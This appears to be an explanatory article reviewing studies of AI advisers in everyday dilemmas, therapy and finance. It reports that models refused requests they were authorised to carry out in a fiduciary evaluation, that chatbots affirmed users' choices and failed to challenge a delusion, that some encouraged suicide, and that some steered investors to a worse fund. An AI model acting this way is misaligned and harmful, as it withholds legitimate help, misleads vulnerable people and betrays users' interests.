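The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on mood, anxiety, sleep and other subjects, into one well-being score. They report that the conversations temporarily improved well-being, but less so when people discussed a personal problem. Straight after the chat, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, well-being had returned roughly to where it started, and the gap between the groups was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher for the advice group.

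People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement than people who didn't. But the same was true in the control group, where a tip about watercolours is unlikely to have solved a problem such as a troubled marriage. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may have been doing better for other reasons.

The treatment group showed no extra benefit over the control group, which spent the same time with the same model to account for the effect of a pleasant chat with a machine. The trial can't show that talking to GPT-4o has no effect, because every group had a conversation. It also didn't include a human adviser, and twenty minutes with a friend might have just as little effect on a general well-being score three weeks later.

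That score is also a crude way to judge advice. Someone who finally books a blood test or leaves a bad relationship may have acted wisely without feeling happier. If the daughter took good advice to stop pressing her father and he died sooner, she might feel worse for months.

The results on harm were fairly reassuring. A filter checked GPT-4o's messages before participants saw them, and 0.09% of the messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such message. Symptoms of depression or anxiety got markedly worse for similar proportions of the advice and hobby groups. But each participant had only one conversation, and ordinary users don't have that filter.

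### Goals, careers and other people

Advice may have clearer effects on narrower outcomes than on general well-being. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports that, among employed adults, AI help with setting goals led to more progress after two weeks. The researchers attribute this to social accountability, the sense of having to answer to someone. A friend or relative who promised to ask about the goals might have the same effect.

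Sometimes it is unclear whether a change is an improvement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either by talking to GPT-4o or by writing answers in an online journal. Those who talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans. That could be a loss, or it could mean that some of them realized in time that they were following a parent's plan rather than their own.

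Repeated use may also change how people feel about asking each other for advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Some of the models had information about the user from earlier sessions or a questionnaire. How close people felt to the model, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on this personalisation. Seeking advice from AI also affected how willing people said they were to seek it from humans, but every participant used AI, so the changes over the five days might have had other causes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers three weeks and includes a group that used no AI. The effect named in its title wouldn't show up in an assessment of whether a particular piece of advice was good.

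### A model, a stranger or nobody

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, did include human advisers. They entered people in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some people first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Higher ratings in the table mean more of the quality.

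| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Rated rationality | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Rated trustworthiness | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Rated sycophancy | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |
| Words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |

People thought far better of the AI, but the differences in donations were not statistically significant. This does not prove that advice had no effect, since the figures are compatible with the AI lowering donations by about £10, or raising them by about £1, compared with no advice. People in the two advice groups had also named an amount before the chat began, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

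The results may have been so close because the AI and human advisers suggested similar amounts. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how much to give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that in the conversations it had accommodated the views of the people it was advising. An adviser that kept recommending £97 might have changed donations more, though nobody tested one. The contrast also shows that a model's answers to a questionnaire about values are a poor guide to what it will recommend in conversation.

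The experiment helps address the dispute over whether it is fair to compare AI's flattery with the bluntness of Reddit users. Its human advisers chatted privately, with no audience to impress, and still affirmed people's choices much less often than the AI did. The AI never challenged people outright, and the humans did so in only 3% of conversations.

However, the human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they wrote about as much in a whole conversation as a person might put in one text message. A relative or a professional might have done better. Over a third of the people they advised did not believe their adviser was human, although donations and most ratings followed the same pattern among those who did. Since there is no correct amount to give to charity, we can't tell from the donations whose advice was better.

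### Rated against a professional ethicist

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. They had 900 people rate advice from both. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder adds that the study covered 50 dilemmas and that ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

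The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to treating the quick judgements of online workers as more reliable than an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. A hurried reader may mark down an answer because it is demanding. This is a reasonable worry about any study that measures moral advice by its popularity.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's answers with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from his column, all published after the release of the GPT-4 version they tested. They gave the model one of Appiah's answers as a guide to style, and included academics and clergy among their raters. Raters who didn't know the source found GPT-4's and Appiah's answers equally useful on average. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The academics and clergy picked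 it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, so they could easily have had no real preference.

In a second experiment, 642 people took the position of the reader who had written to the column. Those who had not yet seen any advice preferred a human adviser in 72.6% of cases. The figure was 53.2% among people who read both answers with the authors named, and 46.3% among those who read them with the names hidden. Meincke and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI advice fades once people see how good it is. But part of the drop may be due to a change in the question, since the first group said whom they would rather hear from and the others said which answer was more useful.

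### Distrusted but followed

People's stated distrust of AI moral advice seems genuine. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,604 participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it recommended whatever would do the most good overall, such as sacrificing one person to save several. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds that they also had less trust in advice that put the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home. Participants expected AI to reason this way. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human.

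Whether that expectation is right depends on the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. GPT-4o advised diverting it in 41.5% of its answers, and o1-mini in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man in front of it, GPT-4o never advised pushing him, but o1-mini did in 40.1% of its answers. Newer models have since replaced both.

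Tone also affects trust. PsyPost describes a study in which people tended to trust a warm chatbot more when little was at stake. In serious cases, they thought a competent-sounding one was more capable of moral feeling. A caring tone may therefore not win the daughter's trust on a question about her father's life.

Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from following AI advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a buyer online for $300, along with advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable, yet the advice shifted their judgements by roughly 13 points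 on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two groups.

In a second study, 490 people first tried an AI adviser instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated it very poorly, but when it then gave ordinary advice about a dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people who had used the useful version.

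Landes and colleagues infer from a third study, with 663 people, that people check whether advice looks good enough and, if it does, adopt the recommendation without being convinced by the reasons. All the advice was selfish, but some participants got sensible reasons, some got a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma, and some got nonsense about sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. Sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation, which moved them about 7 points towards the selfish option. The nonsense moved them about 7 points the other way. These results suggest that people were not judging advice by its reasons regardless of its source, which is what philosophers who worry about moral deference would want them to do.

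Another possible explanation is that people supplied the reason themselves. Anyone can see why $300 is better than $200, and the restatement reminded them of both prices, so they may not have been merely deferring. Advice with a less obvious justification would be a better test. The study still weakens the hope that a model could keep the daughter from deferring by explaining itself, because she might not use the reasons it gives.

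A model may also influence people who never consulted it, through the advice its users give them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a model and then wrote their own advice, which resembled what their model had said. This resemblance is hard to interpret, because models pick up their users' phrasing too. Participants' value priorities also shifted for a while towards more personal concerns.

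### The study nobody has run

Whether people trust an adviser, rate its advice highly, act on it and benefit from it are separate questions, often with different answers. Participants trusted a philosopher more than ChatGPT, but both persuaded them equally. They trusted ChatGPT-5.5 more than a stranger but gave similar amounts to charity whichever one advised them. Most of the people in the AI Security Institute's trial said they had followed the advice, but it left them no happier than a chat about hobbies did. High ratings published by a company for its model's advice show that people like the advice, but they are poor evidence that it helps them. Surveys in which people say they distrust AI are also poor evidence that they will ignore its advice.

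None of these experiments followed people who made the same kinds of real decisions with advice from either a human or a model. Such a study could recruit people who will soon have to make decisions such as whether to accept a job in another city or move a parent into a care home. Researchers would randomly offer them an hour with an experienced human adviser, an hour with a model, or neither, and follow them for a year. They would record what people decided, whether they went through with it and whether they would choose the same again. They would also need to ask the other people affected, since a daughter might be content with a decision that her father regretted.

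Cost may be one reason nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each, and so nearly 1,600 hours of a human adviser's time. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a good outcome, which is difficult when the right choice depends on a family's values. Researchers couldn't assign people friends and relatives as advisers, either. Participants in every group would keep asking their own, so the study would measure what a professional or a model adds to the advice people already get.

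## What does missing empathy change in medicine and mental health care?

Medical researchers have measured for decades whether patients do better when clinicians show more empathy. More recently, some have tested AI therapy in trials that track people's symptoms for weeks instead of asking readers what they think of a reply. Together, these studies suggest what patients might lose or gain if a model did part of a clinician's work.

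### Does a clinician's empathy improve health?

Empathy seems to help patients a little. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) combined seven randomised trials of empathic consultations. Pain, anxiety and satisfaction improved on average by 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.32). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average patient who had an empathic consultation did better than about 57% of patients in the comparison groups.

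The review also covered trials in which clinicians encouraged patients to expect a benefit. Their encouragement had a larger effect, 0.43, on outcomes the reviewers classed as psychological, mostly ratings of pain. But a doctor can honestly raise a patient's hopes only when there are grounds for hope, and the daughter's father may not have many.

Individual trials sometimes found effects that patients would notice. *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?* cites a trial of 180 GPs and 842 patients with osteoarthritis, in which training the GPs in empathy reduced the patients' pain by one point on a ten-point scale. Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of practitioner empathy on patient satisfaction*, found 14 trials that all pointed towards greater satisfaction. However, all 14 raised at least some concern about bias, and the reviewers could not put a firm figure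 on the effect.

Studies without random assignment report stronger links. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* (Licciardone, Tran and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,470 adults with chronic low back pain for 12 months. Patients of very empathic physicians had less pain and functioned better than those of slightly empathic ones, and empathy was more strongly linked to good outcomes than opioids or back surgery were. The study doesn't show that empathy works better than surgery, because surgeons tend to operate on the worst backs and patients who are recovering may think better of their doctors.

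*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples totaling 6,138 psychotherapy clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome. The square of that correlation, about 8%, is the share of variation the two measures have in common. That is a lot for a single feature of therapy, although clients who are getting better may also find their therapists more understanding.

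### Feeling it, saying it and getting it right

These studies mostly measured expressed empathy. According to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, the seven trials compared patients of clinicians trained to be more empathic with patients of untrained clinicians. Such training teaches behaviour, which a clinician could adopt without feeling more empathy. In therapy, empathy ratings from clients, observers and therapists themselves predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. A client's sense of being understood therefore seems to matter more than the therapist's score on such a test.

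A model that sounds empathic may not do patients as much good as a clinician who sounds equally empathic, because sounding empathic involves more than using the right phrases. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, looked at remarks in which therapists reflect back what they have understood, such as "it sounds as if you felt ignored". Across 43 samples, such remarks had virtually no relation to how well the session or treatment went.

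The researchers counted good and bad reflections alike, and they entered a correlation of zero wherever a study reported only that a result was not significant. Both choices would tend to hide a real effect. But they also examined transcripts, which suggest that the count misses how well the therapist reads and responds to the client. In one, a therapist wrongly guesses that a client is criticising herself, overlooks signs that she is about to disagree, and slightly damages the relationship. In a successful exchange, the therapist says how they understand the client, watches the client's reaction and adjusts.

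This matters for AI because models' replies to people in distress tend to follow a template of paraphrase, validation and advice, so they contain plenty of reflections. Whether these replies help a patient may depend on how the model responds when the patient says a reflection is wrong.

A clinician who shares a patient's feelings can even hinder treatment. In *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, Nook and Zaki (2026) discuss exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared situation and learns to tolerate the fear. A therapist who takes on too much of the patient's anxiety may offer reassurance to relieve both of them, which teaches the patient that the fear was unbearable. Nook and Zaki recommend that therapists share less of a patient's feeling in exposure therapy and more in motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change.

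A model that feels nothing can still reassure a patient too much during exposure therapy, because its training rewarded agreeable answers. The patient would be no better off than with a therapist who did so to relieve their own anxiety.

None of this evidence shows that patients benefit only if their clinician feels something. Halpern may still be right that good clinicians rely on their feelings to know when to speak and when to change course. If so, a model would need another way to do this.

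### The Therabot trial

The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI appeared in March 2025. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a language model they trained further on therapy dialogues written or selected by experts. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

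Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. But people on the waiting list improved too. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical review of the trial, gives the changes on a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

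| | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score after 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 |
| Fall in depression score after 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 |

People with no access to the app therefore improved by roughly half as much as its users did. The remaining difference, between three and four points, is still worthwhile. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.84 for anxiety after four weeks and 0.82 for worries about weight, both large by the usual conventions.

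Users also rated their *therapeutic alliance* with Therabot (their trust in it and their sense of working together on shared goals) about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. They spent an average of about six hours with the app, often started conversations themselves, and used it more at bad times such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

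Jacobson compares the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial had no human therapists. Participants knew whether they had the app, and waiting for treatment can be discouraging. The participants were also unusually well educated and probably more open to AI than most patients. The trial is good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting, but it can't show whether people would have done better with someone who cared about them.

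Trials of older chatbots, many of which followed scripts, had broadly similar results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies. Depression fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. According to *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status*, students who used a chatbot for four weeks improved more than students who worked through self-help reading, though only 83 took part. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, reports that a newer review of generative AI found modest reductions in depression, but that the trials were too weak to show that the technology itself was responsible.

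### Human and AI feedback in the same treatment

A Swedish trial came much closer to isolating what a human adds. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave adults with social anxiety a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test fearful thoughts and face what they avoid. Four groups received written feedback on their exercises about once a week, two from a human therapist and two from an OpenAI model. The researchers told one group in each pair the truth about the source and misled the other. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list.

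On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, people who took the course scored nearly 14 points better than people who waited. Human feedback did an estimated 1.15 points better than AI feedback, with a 95% interval from 3.62 points in favour of AI to 5.91 in favour of humans. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "no worse" only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, and they could not. The trial stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 participants.

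Before the course, 74% of people rated the course as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. But what they were told about the source of the feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms or their therapeutic alliance. This seems to count against the idea that care works only if the patient believes somebody feels it. The deception only partly worked, though. At the end, participants guessed the source of the feedback on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human).

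| Who wrote the feedback | Told "a human" | Told "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 58 | 30 |
| An AI | 35 | 22 |

People who received AI feedback labelled as human mostly suspected a machine, so few participants were confident that a person had written to them.

A larger problem is that people who got no feedback did about as well as those who got it. If a weekly message made little difference whoever wrote it, the trial is weak evidence on whether an empathic human would have helped more. Many participants also dropped out, including 24 of the 44 in the group without feedback, so feedback could still have a moderate benefit. For patients, a well-designed course may help a good deal without much empathy from anyone.

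A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out and changed none of them. The trial also excluded people at significant risk of suicide. Its results therefore apply to supervised AI with fairly stable patients.

### Good at empathy, worse at fitting the treatment

Studies of AI therapy sessions often find that the AI's weakness is not a lack of warmth. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), 65 students with mild or moderate troubles, such as perfectionism or fear of giving presentations, each spent 30 minutes with a CBT chatbot. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on a standard scale of therapists' competence, where 40 out of 66 counts as adequate.

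The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. When the researchers counted only the six most rigorous of those studies, the difference was no longer significant.

The overall score combines uneven results across different skills. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot did better than human practitioners at communicating empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It did worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, helping them discover things for themselves, and adapting its methods to the individual. This is what one would expect if the chatbot had learned how a good session sounds but did not reliably work out what the student needed. For example, a student who fears presentations because they were once humiliated at school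 needs different exercises from one who has never prepared properly.

The comparison is indirect, since the human scores came from other studies with other patients. The raters also knew they were scoring a machine, and the scale was designed for recordings of speech. Herbener adds that skill in a session is not the same as effectiveness. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes a smaller head-to-head comparison that had a similar result on technique. A psychiatrist experienced in CBT consistently scored better than ChatGPT at delivering it by text.

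### Stigma and unsafe replies

Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and other universities presented the best-known study of failures in 2025. They first gave models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and asked questions such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The models' answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Larger and newer models showed about as much stigma as older ones.

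The researchers then sent models and commercial therapy chatbots messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions or other serious symptoms. Human therapists answered appropriately in 93% of cases, and the models in fewer than 80%. In one message, the user says they know they are dead and can't understand why everyone treats them normally. Several chatbots responded with sympathy but didn't say that the user was alive.

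That reply sounds kind, but it fails for much the same reason as the steered version of Claude that praised a frightened painter's "gift". Moore and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a likely cause. Their tests used brief exchanges, and a therapist who knew the patient might have good reasons to answer a delusion less directly. But a system that offers agreement as support is most dangerous to people who need help with the beliefs themselves.

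The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but a newer evaluation suggests that the general problem persists. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes an assessment of 810 chatbot conversations in which the systems frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. The assessment used a different method, so it can't show how much newer models have improved on the specific failures that Moore and colleagues found.

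*AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) mentions several documented cases in which AI encouraged a person to end their life. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. That month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which a lonely or desperate person is likely to have. The company has denied that it caused his death.

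These cases show that the harm is real but not how common it is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would have been more than a million people a week. Nobody knows how many of them the model helped and how many it made worse. Finding out would require following up with these users, which a chatbot company normally has no way to do.

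### What text leaves out in a crisis

Suppose the daughter's father, alone one evening, writes that he can't go on. He might mean with chemotherapy or with living, and the text alone doesn't show which. A nurse on the ward would hear how he said it and see whether he had eaten. *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025) lists other things a clinician can do and a bot can't, including holding a frightened child's hand and sitting in silence with a dying patient. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) notes that clinicians use silence to give patients room for their feelings. If the father stops typing in a chat, a model can't detect whether he is thinking, crying or no longer there.

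Patients may not need all of this every time. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* found that patients who rated their GP's empathy highly had about six times the odds of feeling better able to cope with their illness as those who rated it low, whether they consulted by telephone (6.4) or face to face (6.2). These ratings can't prove that empathy caused the benefit, but they suggest that patients can get much of what they value without being in the room. However, a telephone call still conveys tone and pauses, which typed messages don't.

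Some of the gaps have little to do with empathy. If the nurse thinks the father is in danger, she can call a psychiatrist, stay until one arrives and check on him the next morning. Her job and her hospital make this possible even on a day when she feels nothing. Muthukumar says that models lack an alert system and crisis management. Developers can supply part of this support. When Therabot detected signs of suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line, and its daily prompts provided a simple kind of follow-up.

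The Dartmouth researchers used trained staff to read Therabot's replies after it sent them, rather than relying on the button. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff stepped in only about once per thousand messages, but about once for every four participants. A popular chatbot that needed intervention at the same rate but had no staff would leave many people without that help.

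Models might be more useful in a crisis as assistants to people. The psychologist Amit Goldenberg found that ChatGPT was better than about 80% of human participants at suggesting kinder ways to see a painful event. Goldenberg told Sidik that volunteers on grief and addiction hotlines sometimes freeze when a conversation becomes very dark, and that AI could suggest what to say. The volunteer would still hear the caller's voice and decide whether to send help.

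### The clinicians people actually get

Many patients don't see a nurse who has time to notice everything. Howick, who directs a centre for empathic healthcare at the University of Leicester, argues that AI beats doctors at expressing empathy because health systems have turned doctors into robots. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, and must follow set protocols for much of the rest. At least a third of GPs worldwide report burnout, and in some specialties it exceeds 60%. Official inquiries into avoidable deaths in British hospitals have named a lack of empathy among the causes.

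Training has limited effect against these pressures. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a 2026 review, found that courses improved clinicians' own ratings of their empathy more consistently than the empathy patients experienced. Some clinicians kept using the communication techniques they had learned but expressed less empathy over time. Sharing patients' emotions may itself exhaust clinicians. Muthukumar cites research linking it to more burnout, and linking understanding patients and feeling compassion for them to less burnout.

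Howick thinks it would be "exactly backward" for machines to provide empathy while exhausted people do technical work. He wants AI to do the paperwork instead. This arrangement is more attractive, but it depends on hospitals giving the time saved back to patients, when they could just as easily use it to book more appointments.

Many people with mental health problems have no clinician. Jacobson estimates that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, and the head of one British mental health trust told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy exceed a year. For these patients, a waiting list is the right comparison for Therabot, even though it is a weak test of what empathy adds. The Swedish trial suggests also comparing Therabot with a self-help course, which also helps people who would otherwise wait and can't encourage a delusion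 that a patient types into it.

### How regulators have answered

Several American states passed laws on AI in mental health care that took effect between May 2025 and January 2026. The laws address different dangers.

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or make treatment recommendations that the therapist has not reviewed and approved. The ban on detecting emotions keeps therapists from using the kind of empathy for which models have the best evidence, although it also protects clients from confident misreadings.

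Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale of users' data. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support, to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

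The Illinois and Nevada laws mainly restrict what companies may sell as therapy, but many people confide in general-purpose chatbots that aren't sold as therapy. California's approach fits those users better, because the duty to respond to a crisis applies whether or not the product is called treatment. But a referral is only a small part of what the nurse could do for the father.

None of these four laws requires a company to show that its chatbot helps people get better. The US Food and Drug Administration can demand that evidence for products that claim to treat an illness. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI products for mental health, the agency had not authorised any. A company can often avoid this review by describing its app as a general wellness tool, so an app that millions of people use in distress may face less testing than one that a clinic prescribes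 to a few hundred patients.

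## Can an adviser that cannot be held to account be trusted on money and law?

Suppose the daughter also has a power of attorney, which lets her pay her father's bills and manage his savings. If she consults a financial adviser or a lawyer, that person will probably be a stranger who knows far more than she does and may earn more by advising her badly. Societies have therefore given such advisers reasons to behave well that don't depend on kindness.

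### What keeps a human adviser honest

Human advisers can owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests before their own, although not everyone who sells investments owes it in full. A regulator can take away an adviser's licence, and a client who loses money through bad advice can sue. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets. Advisers also depend on their reputations, because dissatisfied clients leave and tell other people.

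Nobody seems to have measured how much of professionals' good conduct comes from these pressures and how much from sympathy for clients. But sympathy often fails to stop advisers from acting against clients when they can profit from it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites research in which insurance agents on commission recommended products that were certain to leave customers worse off than an available alternative. Other research found that brokers sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities when it paid them to do so.

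The penalties don't always work either. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year.

Even so, stricter rules seem to help. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) simulated increasingly strict fiduciary duties and found that the quality of advice kept improving. This suggests that advisers' concern for clients was not enough on its own.

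However, some advisers believe in the bad advice they give. Greubel and colleagues also cite evidence that advisers put their own money into the costly products they recommend. Kindness and fear of a lawsuit won't correct an honest mistake. Rules also can't cover everything a good adviser does, such as noticing during a market crash that a client is about to panic and sell everything.

### The same pleasant manner

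MIT finance professor Andrew Lo and his graduate-student co-author, Jillian Ross, argue in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice* (2024) that language models lack the feelings that help a human adviser behave well. They call a model "inherently sociopathic" compared with a typical human, much as some philosophers compare models to psychopaths. Lo and Ross think a model imitates emotion by manipulating symbols, without deeply understanding what other people feel or want. It can argue either side of a question because neither matters to it, so it can give good and bad financial advice in the same pleasant, convincing manner, without the hesitation that might warn a client.

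The claim about understanding looks weaker than it did in 2024, because researchers have since found that Claude represents users' emotions internally and that these representations influence its behaviour. But a model could understand the daughter's fear perfectly and still give her the wrong tax rate in a kind tone. A human adviser's manner is also a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because someone who believes in an overpriced fund will sound sincere. Lo and Ross also accept that much financial advice doesn't need empathy. The mathematics of choosing investments usually reduces a client's feelings to a single number for how much risk the client will accept.

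Lo has since become more optimistic about how models talk to clients. Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* describes how Lo asked two versions of ChatGPT what someone should do after losing more than a quarter of their life savings. The 2022 version gave reasonable advice in a neutral tone, apart from one suggestion that would be wrong for most investors. GPT-5.2 began with sympathy, which Lo thought was exactly what the situation called for.

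Andrew Lo objects that nothing happens to a model that gives bad advice. According to *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026), human advisers who breach their fiduciary duty face regulatory penalties, lawsuits and sometimes criminal charges. Lo argues that without such accountability, the principle of acting in a client's best interest "has no teeth".

This shows that punishing a model would be pointless, but someone can still be held to account for its advice, just as courts can make a car manufacturer pay when its brakes fail. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

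Penalties on a company may still work differently from penalties on a person. An adviser who could lose a licence over the daughter's case has a reason to be careful with it, while a company with millions of users might treat a few payouts as a cost of doing business. But such a company can also correct a mistake for every user at once, which no regulator can do with human advisers.

### Building a loyal adviser

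Lo's group is trying to design a model that meets the fiduciary standard. Lo plans to train it on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, which he calls a "fossil record" of the ways people have exploited investors. Woods reports that Lo also wants to add specialised components for human-like empathy, humility and fairness, and to release the model free to the public. Humility would include recognising when the model needs more information before giving advice.

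A model that knows how people have cheated investors could use that knowledge to protect clients or to cheat them. Lo and Ross give the example of someone who tells a model to minimise their taxes, even illegally, as long as an auditor would be very unlikely to notice. Knowing the law thoroughly would make a model better at this. Lo's model would therefore have to internalise the norm of loyalty, not just learn to describe it.

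Current models can follow a duty of loyalty when someone spells it out. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* describes a test with 47 scenarios in which a model was told its fiduciary duties. It followed clear-cut rules, such as asking for confirmation and refusing kickbacks, almost perfectly. Its more interesting failure was refusing requests it had the authority to carry out. But a bank or broker could give a model very different instructions.

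### When the adviser works for somebody else

Greubel and colleagues tested what happens when the instructions favour the seller. According to University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), 3,700 people took part. Those in the role of investor decided how much to put into an imaginary fund in each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Each provider charged a fixed fee for every purchase and took a percentage at the end:

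final value = (amount paid in each period − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × market growth

Suppose the daughter pays in $100 each time. Provider A charges $2 per purchase and 10% at the end, and provider B charges $6 and 4%. Before market growth, she keeps $88.20 of each payment with A and $90.24 with B. Market growth multiplies both figures equally, so B is better whatever the market does. If she paid in only $40 each time, A would be better.

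Some investors chose a provider alone, while others first consulted a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote a particular one. Compared with investors who chose alone, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when investors learned that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, even though disclosing such conflicts is a common way to protect clients.

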